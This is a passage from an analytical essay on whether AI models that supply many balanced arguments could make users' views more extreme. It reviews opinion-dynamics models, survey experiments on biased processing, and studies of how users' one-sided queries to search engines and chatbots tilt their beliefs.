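A second paper, *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022), estimates β differently. Banisch and Shamon simulated 500 people who exchanged arguments with one another and received random arguments from a balanced outside source, then looked for the settings that best reproduced the spread of opinion in the German survey. Moderate bias again fitted best, and gas and biomass still had the lowest values, but the other four came in a different order. They want the experiment repeated on other issues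 and populations, with attitudes measured again some weeks later, because nobody knows yet whether the changes last.

The simulations in their first paper also show that moderation depends heavily on the supply of arguments staying balanced. At β = 0.4, a person who reads the full set of eight arguments is expected to become more moderate. But when 1,078 simulated people with the same β passed arguments to one another, the whole population quickly ended up at one extreme. Once one side has a small lead, more of its arguments circulate, and even a weak bias then makes the lead grow.

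### Arguments about what each person cares about most

Defenders of the older findings could reply that few people care enough about biomass to defend their opinion of it. Velez and Liu designed their experiments to meet this objection by asking each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, turned the answer into a rating question and wrote arguments for and against that position. A supporter of universal healthcare might read that it is unfair to make people choose between basic needs and medical care, or that equal access would mean long waits.

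In the first two experiments, participants read four supporting arguments, four opposing ones, or a balanced set of two each, and wrote down their thoughts about every argument. Some were told to judge whether the arguments were true. Others were told to think about what the arguments meant to them given their existing beliefs, which should have encouraged bias.

The bias appeared in the first experiment, which had 1,782 usable participants. People dismissed or disparaged about 9% of the arguments when all four supported their view and about 25% when all four opposed it. Yet the groups' attitudes afterwards differed by less than 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. Among people told to consider their own beliefs, those who read the mixed set finished 0.88 points less certain, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read only supporting arguments.

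Participants might have repeated their first answer to look consistent, so in the second experiment Velez and Liu waited a week between the two measurements. They again found no shift toward more extreme views on people's core issues. Among participants told to be accurate, those who read opposing or mixed arguments were slightly less certain than those who read supporting ones, by 0.17 and 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

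These results are evidence against the idea that caring about an issue is enough to make balanced arguments backfire. They are weaker evidence about people with mild views, because the participants had almost no room to become more extreme. In the first experiment, average certainty before reading was 97 out of 100, and in the second, the average attitude on core issues was 6.76 out of 7. The results don't conflict with Banisch and Shamon's, because their formula predicts that people at the very end of the scale will moderate, however biased they are. The tenant, who mildly supports rent control, is more like the German participants at +1 or +2 than like these people.

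The second experiment also included an issue on which each person had no strong opinion. Among people told to be accurate, those who read the mixed set finished 0.38 points lower on the seven-point scale than those who read only supporting arguments. What people read made more difference on this issue than on issues they felt strongly about. The gap could mean that the mixed set moderated people's views, that the supporting set strengthened them, or both.

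In the remaining experiments, Velez and Liu replaced the balanced sets with a single paragraph arguing against each person's position. In the third, people read either a passionate but civil rebuttal or an unrelated text. The rebuttal weakened attitudes by about half a point out of seven and left certainty unchanged. It worked better on people who knew more about politics, although theories of biased reasoning usually predict that such people will resist most.

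For the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu asked the model for an emotionally charged attack. A supporter of free public college, for example, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. They also added two measures that left more room for scores to rise: attitude defence, a person's willingness to defend the position in settings such as a public interview, and what they call extremity, the willingness to make sacrifices for it. People who read the attack scored 0.19 points higher on defence and 0.18 points higher on extremity than people who read an unrelated text.

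This experiment changed the wording and the measures at the same time, so either could explain the new result. The fifth experiment separated them by testing civil and hostile paragraphs on the same measures. The hostile version raised extremity again but did not raise defence. The civil version had no measurable effect on extremity and lowered defence by 0.22 points. The wording therefore explains the different results, although only the effect on extremity appeared in both experiments.

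None of the five experiments raised certainty on an ordinary certainty scale. The closest result was a rise in attitude defence in the fourth experiment, which did not recur in the fifth. What Velez and Liu call extremity is closer to commitment than to a position on a scale from against to for. For example, a person can become more willing to make sacrifices for free college without wanting more of it.

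Hostility might also help explain why Taber and Lodge, who used heated material from interest groups, found stronger attitudes where many others did not. None of these experiments tested a balanced set of hostile arguments written by AI. If the tenant asks an assistant for the case against rent control, she will presumably get something like the civil version, unless she asks for a hostile one.

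## Why a larger stock of arguments could produce more extreme views

In Banisch and Shamon's formula, a mild view starts to become more extreme once a person's bias, β, exceeds 2/M, where M is the number of arguments on each side. With four arguments a side, the threshold is 0.5, which is about the German participants' level of bias. With forty a side, it would be 0.05, and almost anyone with any bias would exceed it. In 2023, Deffuant and colleagues used the same rule for accepting arguments to simulate the effect of an unlimited supply.

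### Twelve arguments or an endless supply

The model describes one reader, who starts with a prior between -1 and +1, then adds 1 for every favourable argument she accepts and subtracts 1 for every opposing one. The running total is her balance, b. Her chance of accepting a new argument follows Banisch and Shamon's formula, with b in place of o. She decides about each argument only once.

The "offline" version represents newspapers and television. It has six arguments on each side, and each round presents two from each side at random. Repeats have no effect, so her view is fixed once she has met all twelve. In the "online" version, she considers four new arguments each round. The chance that she picks a favourable one is 1/(1 + e^(-γb)), where γ is the strength of her steering. At γ = 0, each pick is equally likely to come from either side, so the two sides balance on average, though not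 in every round.

Deffuant and colleagues define her attitude as her chance of accepting a favourable argument minus her chance of accepting an opposing one. This equals tanh(βb/2) and runs from -1 to +1. Her extremity is the absolute value of her attitude. With a prior of 0 and no steering, average extremity after ten rounds was as follows.

| β | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
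| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

Offline, extremity barely changed after the fourth or fifth round. Online, it was still rising at the tenth round, except where it had almost reached 1. Setting γ to 0.2 or 0.4 raised extremity further.

Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The offline balance cannot exceed 6, which at β = 0.25 caps extremity at 0.64, below the online average. The online reader also reads forty different arguments, while the offline reader sees at most twelve, so the comparison does not separate the effect of wider choice from the effect of more reading.

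If people add arguments up, reading more of them can move even an unbiased reader further from neutral. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each argument. After twelve arguments, six on each side, her balance would be about 1.4 away from zero on average. After forty, it would be about 3.6 away. As a share of what she has read, though, the imbalance shrinks from about 11% to 9%. The argument about abundance therefore depends largely on whether people add arguments up or average them.

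### More extreme, but on which side?

The prediction about the tenant also requires the prior to be amplified. Deffuant and colleagues measured this separately by giving the reader a prior of 0.5 and averaging her signed attitude across runs, so that runs ending at opposite extremes cancel out. In their example, the average starts at 0.05 and after ten rounds reaches 0.08 offline and 0.18 online.

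The paper's account of how this varies with β is hard to follow. According to the paper, without steering, the prior grows relatively more online when β is between 0.1 and 0.25, and relatively more offline when β is above 0.25. But according to the next paragraph, amplification is higher online for all values of β, which may refer only to runs with steering. The example chart is also labelled β = 0.25, while its caption gives 0.2, and only 0.2 fits a starting attitude of 0.05.

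The appendix lists the rules for moving from one round to the next but no results that would settle the matter. One rule also doesn't match the main text. Every argument must be new to the offline reader in the first round, but the appendix gives each one only a one-in-three chance of being new. The lower chance slows her learning, so it cannot explain why her prior would grow more.

An approximate hand calculation, using the main text's version of offline learning, starts with an average attitude of 0.12. At β = 0.5 the average ends near 0.31 online and 0.29 offline, and at β = 1 it ends near 0.45 online and 0.55 offline. The order therefore seems to reverse at a β somewhat above 0.5, not at 0.25. The likely reason is that the offline reader always gets two arguments from each side, while the online reader's coin tosses sometimes give her three or four from one side. When the bias is strong,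 a lopsided first round can outweigh a small prior.

At β = 0.5, online readers end up far more extreme than offline ones, but their priors have grown by about the same amount. An average of 0.31 when nearly everybody is close to +1 or -1 means that about a third of the online readers have become extreme on the side opposite their initial leaning. Chance matters less when the prior is larger. With a head start of one and a half arguments instead of half of one, only about one in ten would switch sides.

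An endless supply of arguments is therefore much more likely to produce a strong view than to preserve the reader's original one. The tenant's own view will grow stronger only if she has a fairly solid initial lean or does some steering, which amplified the prior more in these simulations. How strongly real users steer is an empirical question.

### Ten items against a hundred

In *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance*, Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch (2025) compared a fixed stock of 10 items with a fixed stock of 100, dropping the earlier contrast between a fixed set and a constantly renewed one. The reader draws from the stock at random, so nothing steers which items the reader sees. Deffuant and colleagues ran the comparison on two quite different simulated readers to check that the result did not depend on one theory of how people change their minds.

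One reader follows persuasive-argument theory much as before. Half the arguments are for and half against, and each one she accepts counts for α = 0.3 instead of 1. She starts out neutral and believes none of the arguments. Each time she comes across an argument, she decides again whether to believe it, so she can drop one she accepted earlier. At β = 0.5, her attitude fluctuates around neutral when there are 10 arguments, but when there are 100 it usually moves to one extreme and stays there.

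The other reader follows a bounded-confidence model, in which people ignore any opinion too far from their own. Each item now has its own position, drawn evenly from -1 to +1. If an item is within 0.4 × e^(-3a²) of her attitude a, she moves halfway towards it. Otherwise her attitude doesn't change. The model represents hardening by shrinking this distance as her attitude becomes more extreme. The distance is 0.4 for a neutral reader, 0.19 for a reader at 0.5, and 0.06 for a reader at 0.8.

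Over 10,000 runs of 150 readings each, starting from neutral, attitudes beyond 0.5 were considerably more common with 100 items than with 10. Ten items leave gaps as wide as the reader's window, so she often finds nothing slightly more extreme to move to. A hundred items fill those gaps. The items she will consider lie evenly on both sides of her, so they don't pull her outwards. But when she happens to drift outwards, her window narrows and excludes moderate items she used to accept, which makes it harder for her to drift back. The effect disappears when the window's width is constant.

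A reader in a bounded-confidence model needs extreme content to reach an extreme view. She averages her view with what she reads, so she can never end up beyond the most extreme item she accepts. If every item lay between -0.3 and +0.3, her view would too. A reader in a persuasive-argument model instead adds up the arguments she reads, so ten mild points for rent control can give her a strong view. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, calls this directional updating, meaning that an argument moves people towards its own side whatever they already think.

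Removing extreme content would keep the bounded-confidence reader moderate, but according to Deffuant and colleagues it would only delay the persuasive-argument reader's move to extreme views. If users are like the persuasive-argument reader, an assistant's polite, measured answers would not prevent their views from becoming more extreme.

Some evidence conflicts with the bounded-confidence assumption that people ignore views too far from their own. For the experiments in *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), Keijzer, Mäs and Flache recruited participants on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after they read an argument. Participants moved towards views that differed from their own, and moved more when the source seemed ideologically similar to them. Disagreement apparently weakens influence rather than ending it beyond some threshold.

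### Where the tipping point lies

For the persuasive-argument reader, a tipping point follows from the published equations. Let M be the number of items on each side, and suppose she currently believes *f* favourable and *a* opposing ones, so that her balance is b = α(f - a). She picks one of the 2M items at random and believes it with probability p if it is favourable and 1 - p if it is opposing. Her balance then changes on average by

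(α/2M) × [(Mp - f) - (M(1 - p) - a)].

Since 2p - 1 = tanh(βb/2), this simplifies to

(1/2M) × [αM tanh(βb/2) - b].

When b is small, tanh(βb/2) is nearly βb/2, and the bracket becomes (αMβ/2 - 1)b. A small lean therefore shrinks if αMβ/2 is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A neutral view becomes unstable when

β > 2/(αM).

With α = 1 and M = 4, the formula gives the threshold of 0.5 in Banisch and Shamon's model. The formula is a derivation that does not appear in Deffuant and colleagues' paper, but it accounts for what they found. With α = 0.3, the threshold is 1.33 for 5 arguments a side and 0.13 for 50. Their β of 0.5 falls between the two, so the reader stays near neutral with 5 arguments a side and moves away from neutral with 50.

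Above the threshold, her attitude A settles, on average, where the bracketed term is zero. At that point A = tanh(αMβA/2), which gives these values at β = 0.5.

| Arguments per side | Threshold for β | Attitude she settles near (either sign) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.999 |

In the model, most of the change comes between about 14 and 20 arguments on each side. If the model is right, a long conversation with an assistant might supply enough arguments to produce that change.

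One passage on the method of calculation in the 2025 paper leaves α out of the balance. Without α, the threshold for 5 arguments a side would be 0.4, and the reader with 10 items would settle near 0.71. But Deffuant and colleagues report that she stays moderate, so their results fit the version with α.

In the 2023 online setting, there is no threshold for β. Every argument is new and the reader never drops one, so nothing pulls her back toward neutral. With no steering, each argument moves her balance, b, by ½ tanh(βb/2) on average, which is away from neutral for any β above zero.

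### Does the fiftieth argument count as much as the first?

The threshold falls as M grows only if α stays the same. Keeping α the same is a strong assumption, because it means that a reader who accepts fifty arguments is ten times as far from neutral as one who accepts five, and correspondingly more biased against the other side.

In *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias*, Banisch and Wessels (2024) rescale attitudes to run from -1 to +1 regardless of the number of arguments, and note that the critical value of 0.5 for four arguments a side then becomes 2. By the same conversion, a critical value of 2/M, where M is the number of arguments on each side, becomes 2 for every M. So if a reader's bias depends on the share of arguments she accepts rather than the number, the size of the stock does not affect the threshold.

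The German experiment cannot settle which version is right because everyone in it read the same number of arguments. Hinsz and Davis found that the number of arguments matters as well as their strength, which gives some support to the adding version. But their finding comes from short discussions, so it doesn't show that the fiftieth argument has as much influence as the fifth.

The value β = 0.5 is also used far outside the range where Banisch and Shamon estimated it. Their scale ended at 4, where a person with β = 0.5 still accepts about one opposing argument in eight. With 100 items the balance can reach 15, where the same formula implies that she accepts about one in 1,800. The German data cannot show whether people ever become that closed. In the limited setting, by contrast, the balance cannot exceed 1.5 because there are only 10 items. This caps the attitude at 0.36, so a person could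 not become extreme on that measure whatever she believed. Deffuant and colleagues report that their results hold under a definition of attitude that doesn't depend on β. That answers the objection about the cap, but it doesn't show that people ever reject opposing arguments at the rate the formula implies.

Deffuant and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their model simplifies by giving every argument the same weight and by having people either believe an argument completely or reject it. Equal weights probably favour their conclusion. In the threshold formula, αM is the total weight of the arguments on one side, so unequal weights can be handled by replacing αM with their sum. Suppose the best argument for rent control has a weight of 0.3 and each further one is 10% weaker than the last. The total can then never exceed 3, however long the list, and the threshold never falls below 0.67.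 A reader with β = 0.5 would stay near neutral even with an unlimited supply of arguments.

A stock in which later arguments are weaker seems more realistic than one with fifty equally good arguments on each side. People usually give their best reasons first, and the later ones tend to be special cases or restatements. An assistant can rephrase a dozen points about rent control indefinitely, but that adds to the stock only if readers count a rephrased point as a new one. Deffuant and colleagues would probably answer that online readers can find very specific material that fits their interests and "dig deeper and deeper in their own direction". If so, the thirtieth argument might be the most persuasive one for some readers.

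Neither model includes forgetting. If the reader has a small chance φ of forgetting each argument she holds every time she consults an item, the threshold becomes 2/(αM) + 4φ/α. At φ = 0.03 and 50 arguments a side, it rises from 0.13 to 0.53, and a reader with β = 0.5 no longer becomes extreme, because forgetting limits how many arguments she can accumulate. In Mäs and Flache's model, forgetting had the opposite effect because it made room for another argument on a person's own side.

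The simulated readers never get bored. With 50 arguments on each side and β = 0.5, a small lean grows by about 2.8% with each item consulted, so it takes about 25 items to double. The tenant read perhaps a dozen points in ten minutes, so a small lean would have grown by less than 40%, even before allowing for weaker arguments or forgetting. The prediction therefore concerns people who return to a subject repeatedly. Deffuant and colleagues accept that the process applies only to the minority who consult a lot of information on an issue, and that it is unlikely to cause mass polarization by itself.

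### Are extreme views harder to change?

Both versions of the 2025 model rely on hardening. The most direct evidence for it is the German finding that people at the ends of the scale rated the two sides' arguments most differently. Deffuant and colleagues also cite work by Costello and Bowes on political ideology and absolute certainty. But certainty is confidence in a belief, and a person can be very sure of a view and still give some weight to a good objection.

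In surveys that follow the same people for years, extreme views seem to soften over time. Two such panels cover 16,238 people in total. Participants in the American panel, part of the General Social Survey, answered questions three times at two-year intervals, and those in the Dutch panel, LISS, answered up to 13 times. On most issues, including affirmative action and immigration, people who began with extreme attitudes changed more than moderates did, and mostly moved towards the middle. The exceptions were gay and lesbian rights in the United States and euthanasia in the Netherlands, where people at the extremes had more stable attitudes.

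Some of this movement toward the middle must be regression to the mean. Survey answers contain a random element, so many of the people who give the most extreme answer in the first year usually hold a more moderate view. Their next answer will tend to be more moderate even if nothing has changed. If answers two years apart correlate at 0.7, an invented but reasonable figure, people who start 3 points from the average should be about 2.1 points from it two years later without any persuasion.

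The researchers who analysed the panels tried to rule this out. They reasoned that pure error would affect every question alike, and showed that attitudes on related questions changed together while attitudes on unrelated ones did not (the correlations between similarity and shared change were 0.82 and 0.91). Pure error is therefore unlikely to explain all of the movement. But some of it could still be regression from temporary influences that affect several related answers at once, such as a recent news story or a bad week. A cleaner test would use one year's answers to decide who counts as extreme and then measure change only among later years. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the moderation is real.

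Even if it were all real, it would not directly refute hardening, because the panels recorded how much people changed over the years but not which arguments they had met or how they judged them. Someone might reject most opposing arguments and still become more moderate after having children or when her party changes its line. Over periods of weeks, extreme attitudes are more stable in some studies but not in others. The panels are stronger evidence against the idea that people who reach an extreme stay there, as the simulated readers with 100 items do. Either real people seldom read enough to get into that state, or other influences bring them out of it.

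### A model in which more arguments bring agreement

A similar model in *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation* (Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite result. As in Mäs and Flache's model, each person holds a fixed number of arguments and an exponent sets the strength of homophily. One difference is that a person who copies an argument discards one of her own at random instead of her oldest.

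The population can split only with homophily, and whether it does then depends on how many arguments each person holds. If the population starts out balanced and each person holds two arguments, it splits at any positive homophily exponent. With three arguments each, it splits only if the exponent exceeds about 0.71, and with four, about 1.33. As the number of arguments grows without limit, only consensus is possible.

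Splits in opinion begin by chance here. One exchange moves an opinion by 0.4 on a scale from -1 to +1 if people hold five arguments, but by only 0.04 if they hold fifty. Large random jumps can carry people to the ends of the scale, where they mostly listen to others like themselves, but ordinary compromise outweighs small jumps.

These people adopt whatever argument they receive. Their lack of biased processing is the most obvious difference from Deffuant and colleagues' readers, but adding bias alone would not make a larger stock of arguments harmful. The rescaling above shows that if bias depended on the share of arguments accepted, a larger stock would not change the threshold. A larger stock makes readers' views more extreme only if each further argument they accept makes them more biased, however many they already hold. That assumption reverses the result, but nobody has measured it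 beyond a handful of arguments.

The consensus a population reaches need not be moderate. The average share of favourable arguments stays constant in this model, so a population that starts with 80% favourable arguments will agree on +0.6. The University of Groningen's *how a free flow of information can amplify incorrect ideas* describes another model, in which like-minded groups exchange observations and those that begin with a false belief move further from the truth. Davide Grossi, one of the researchers, thinks that limiting how many observations they could exchange would make this less severe. The harm in that model depends on whom people exchange observations with, so a person using an assistant alone is in a different position unless her questions have the same effect as a like-minded group.

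### An untested prediction

No experiment has tested whether a larger stock of balanced arguments makes people more extreme. Deffuant and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the processes in their models remain "speculative while not confirmed experimentally", and they ended the discussion in their 2023 paper by telling readers to interpret the findings at their own risk. Ordinary opinion surveys would probably not reveal the effect. Deffuant and colleagues calculate that if it made 10% of a population extreme, the change would be indistinguishable from normal uncertainty about how attitudes are distributed.

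A 2023 proposal would extend the German experiment by letting participants choose what to read and controlling how much they could choose from. It would help to vary the number of different arguments separately from the amount of reading. One group could read forty different arguments, another could read twelve several times, and a third could read twelve once. If only the first group became more extreme, variety would matter as assumed in the models. Asking participants afterwards which arguments they remembered and accepted would also show whether the later ones influenced them as much as the first few.

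## How users' questions tilt the arguments they receive

In Deffuant and colleagues' simulations, an endless supply of arguments strengthened the reader's original leaning more reliably if she steered which arguments she received. The prediction about the tenant therefore depends a good deal on the fourth premise, that users ask mainly from their own side.

A user could tilt what she reads by picking sources she expects to agree with, or by wording a question so that only one side's arguments answer it. Psychologists have studied the choice of sources since the 1950s. With an AI assistant, the wording probably matters more than the choice of sources, because she usually gets one answer instead of a list to pick from.

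### Choosing information that agrees

In a typical experiment on selective exposure, people state a view and then choose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, half supporting their view and half opposing it. In 1961, Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose between speeches arguing for each position. Most chose the speech that supported their own view.

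*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results for 300 groups of participants and found a moderate preference for information that agreed with their views (Cohen's d = 0.36, measured in standard deviations, where 0 means no preference). By the paper's conversion, people were almost twice as likely to choose agreeing as opposing information. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people will look at the other side about one time in three. For someone who accepts two more arguments for her side than against it, this nearly two-to-one preference corresponds to a steering strength γ of about 0.33, between the 0.2 and 0.4 that Deffuant and colleagues simulated.

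The preference was stronger for political issues, at 0.46, and it varied a good deal with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Stronger preference (d) | Weaker or reversed (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue's link to the person's values | Strong: 0.51 | Weak: 0.24 |
| Confidence in one's own view | Low: 0.45 | High: 0.23 |
| What the person heard just before choosing | Nothing for or against: 0.38 | Support for their view: 0.16 |
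| Quality of the agreeing information | High: 0.41 | Low: 0.00 |
| Closed-mindedness | High: 0.69 | Low: 0.11 |
| Information more useful for the task | Agreeing: 0.54 | Opposing: -0.39 |

People who were sure of their views avoided the other side less, perhaps because they expected to be able to answer it. The reversal in the last row rests on only 11 groups, several of which expected to take part in a debate. They needed to know the opposing case and could learn it only by reading it. The tenant can instead ask an assistant how supporters answer the objections, and get the objections together with rebuttals. People who would once have read the other side's own writing for this reason may now ask for more arguments for their own side.

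The preference for information supporting one's own side also grew with the number of items on offer. In a 2008 experiment by Fischer and colleagues, participants choosing from two pieces of information leaned towards the opposing one (d = -0.39), while those choosing from ten leaned towards their own side (d = 0.46). A second experiment gave -0.29 for two pieces, 0.65 for four and 0.85 for ten. If this holds generally, a larger choice set both supplies more arguments and increases steering, so the third and fourth premises reinforce each other. But Hart and colleagues suggest that a long list overloads people or prompts them to use their existing view to choose. An assistant's user never sees the long list, so neither explanation clearly applies.

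In a 2001 study by Jonas and colleagues, people who picked articles one at a time, reading each before choosing the next, preferred their own side much more strongly (1.25) than people who made all their choices at once (0.40). Picking one at a time seems closer to a conversation, since the tenant also reads one answer before deciding what to ask next.

The median publication year of this research is 1981, and 84% of the groups consisted of university students. The effect may be larger among other adults, since the 13 groups that included them had an average effect of 0.66.

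### Asking for one side without meaning to

People who want to check a belief tend to look for what they would find if it were true. Even someone who sincerely wants to know whether rent control helps families stay near their schools may type "rent control keeps families in their homes", and the most relevant results will mostly support that claim. Someone who words a question this narrowly may not learn that opposing articles exist, whereas a reader choosing from a list of articles at least sees their titles.

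In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined how people's questions tilt the answers they get, using 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine's effect on health, then wrote the term they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated each term on a scale, for instance from 1 (health risks) to 7 (health benefits), and any rating other than 4 counted as one-sided.

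On every topic, most people wrote neutral terms. Between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided, depending on the topic, and these tended to lean the same way as the person's beliefs. The correlations between beliefs and the direction of the terms were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs account for less than 6% of the variation even at the high end.

The correlation between belief and search term was stronger when people chose the subject themselves. It was 0.34 among another 713 people, who each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had written their term to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out lowered the correlation only to 0.31. The narrow wording therefore seems to be mostly unintentional, though people may not know or admit why they word things as they do. The tenant also picked her own subject, so the correlation of 0.34 is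 probably a better guide to her than the earlier, lower ones.

Searches outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. In the weeks after the US presidential election of November 2020, people in states with a larger Republican vote searched more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the same phrases for Biden (r = 0.53). However, this correlation compares states rather than individuals, and a nervous Biden voter might also have searched for "Trump win".

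### What one-sided results do to beliefs

To measure the effect of wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Participants entered their term in Google, looked at the results and gave their opinion. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. After the search, their opinions differed on all six topics, with each group leaning in the direction of its search term.

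For four of the topics, another 774 people typed nothing themselves and read answers that ChatGPT 3.5 had given to the same opposing terms.

| Topic | One-sided terms people wrote | Correlation with prior belief | Gap after Google results (d) | Gap after ChatGPT answer (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
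| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | – |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | – |

Leung and Urminsky report the caffeine gap for ChatGPT as highly significant, which a d of 0.1 could not be with about 190 people.

The pattern held for ChatGPT even though its answers acknowledged the other side, so these caveats evidently did not cancel the slant of the question. Its answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The gap was much smaller for nuclear energy than after a Google search, but larger for crime, so these figures don't settle whether the caveats helped.

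Participants might just have echoed the search term they received. To check this, the researchers told 251 people that they were seeing search results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same balanced page. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the search results must have caused the earlier gap in beliefs.

In a further experiment, 674 participants each chose a food or drink and entered their own search terms in a custom search engine, which secretly returned Google's results for either the benefits or the risks of that item. On a seven-point scale, those who saw benefits ended at 4.30 and those who saw risks at 3.62. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35. In another study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for caffeine's benefits or its risks and then chose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent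 of those who had searched for benefits chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

In these experiments chance or the researchers set the direction. Another study let people follow their own. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people for their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Half used their own search term, and the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, two people whose beliefs began one point apart would be expected to finish 0.64 points apart. With the broad term, the figure was 0.55. (The paper gives the difference between the groups as 0.14, although these two figures are only 0.09 apart.)

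Leung and Urminsky treat this as evidence that narrow searching keeps beliefs from changing, a weaker claim than the prediction about the tenant. The figure should have been above 1 if people on both sides had become more extreme. Random error in the ratings lowers the figure somewhat even when nobody changes their mind, so it could hide some movement toward the extremes. But error should affect both groups equally, and the difference between them is small. By the paper's estimate of the indirect effect, search wording accounted for only about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs. This evidence suggests that people who search in their own words keep slightly more of their initial view than they otherwise would.

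### Prompting users and broadening answers

A user who notices that her results are one-sided might search again. Leung and Urminsky tested whether this helps with 130 people, half of whom did a second search on caffeine. The correlation between initial and final beliefs was 0.73 among people who searched twice and 0.58 among those who searched once. With about 65 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that a second search made people's final beliefs depend less on their initial ones.

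Asking people to think about the slant worked better. In a study of 431 people who searched for caffeine's benefits or its risks, the researchers asked them to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. The two groups were 1.67 points apart on the seven-point scale (about 1.16 standard deviations) when this question came after they had given their beliefs, and 0.87 points apart (about 0.59 standard deviations) when it came before the search.

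Leung and Urminsky emphasize that this did not remove the effect, but one question halved it, which seems considerable. It probably did not do more because people who know a search is one-sided still don't know what the missing results contain. The tenant could discount what she reads about rent control and still have no argument against it to weigh.

Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that showed 333 people one of four sets of results about caffeine. Three sets covered its benefits, its risks, or both, whatever people had typed, and the fourth matched their own search term. People who saw benefits ended with the most positive beliefs, followed by those who saw both sides. Those who saw risks or the results for their own term were the most negative. Three further experiments compared broader results with the results people would ordinarily get.

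| What people used | Participants | Average belief, ordinary results | Average belief, broader results | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, on age and thinking ability | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Search engine, on caffeine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| Chatbot, on age and thinking ability | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

In the caffeine experiment, the broader list alternated between results for the person's own search term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". In the chatbot experiment, ChatGPT answered each person's question in about 250 words. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with pros, cons and several perspectives. People found the broad answers just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, which matters because a company would hesitate to broaden its answers if users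 found them worse.

All three comparisons are between group averages after the search. Broader answers made people more positive about caffeine and about ageing minds, presumably because their own search terms had returned mostly bad news. These averages do not show whether views became less extreme, which would require both optimists and pessimists to move toward the middle.

The topics were also fairly uncontroversial. Leung and Urminsky left Joe Biden's name out of the ageing experiments to keep party loyalty from affecting the answers, and they expect broader results to have less effect when the subject is politically divisive. Rent control is more divisive than caffeine, though the tenant's mild view of it may still be open to change.

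An assistant can also broaden the question before answering it. Leung and Urminsky noticed that the AI version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on GPT-4, turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did this inconsistently, and narrow search terms about caffeine still shifted its users' beliefs.

### Questions to a chatbot and questions to a search engine

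People tend to type a few keywords into a search engine but whole sentences into a chatbot, which gives them more room to express an opinion. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early direct comparison of the two, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) recruited 115 people in the United States and gave each a contested question about universal health care, student debt or federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

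Forty people used a search engine that listed articles, 38 used a chatbot, and 37 used a chatbot that also linked to its sources. Both chatbots ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-32k-0613). For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. Two coders classified the queries by whether they fitted the person's existing attitude, without knowing which system that person had used.

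| Measure | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreeing queries minus share of opposing queries | 1.5 points | 15.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Attitude change towards own side, on a six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.08 | -0.08 |
| Agreement with an article on own side minus agreement with an opposing one | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

People asked the chatbots more one-sided questions, but each person made only about three and a half queries, so the 15-point difference amounts to roughly one extra agreeing query for every two people. Sharma and colleagues report that 20% of queries were agreeing and 5% opposing, which fits the chatbot users better than the whole sample. About three quarters of the queries therefore leaned neither way. If neutral questions bring balanced answers, this is weaker steering than the two-to-one preference Hart and colleagues found.

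The extra steering did not noticeably change attitudes in any of the three groups, and participants' essays favoured their original side to the same extent in each. Chatbot users did show more bias when judging two new articles afterwards, agreeing more with the one on their own side relative to the other. Sharma and colleagues count this as opinion polarization, but it is closer to biased processing, because it concerns how people judge arguments rather than which position they hold. This bias could matter later if it lasted. They measured it only once, after the search, so the comparison assumes that the groups, with about 40 people in each, were alike beforehand.

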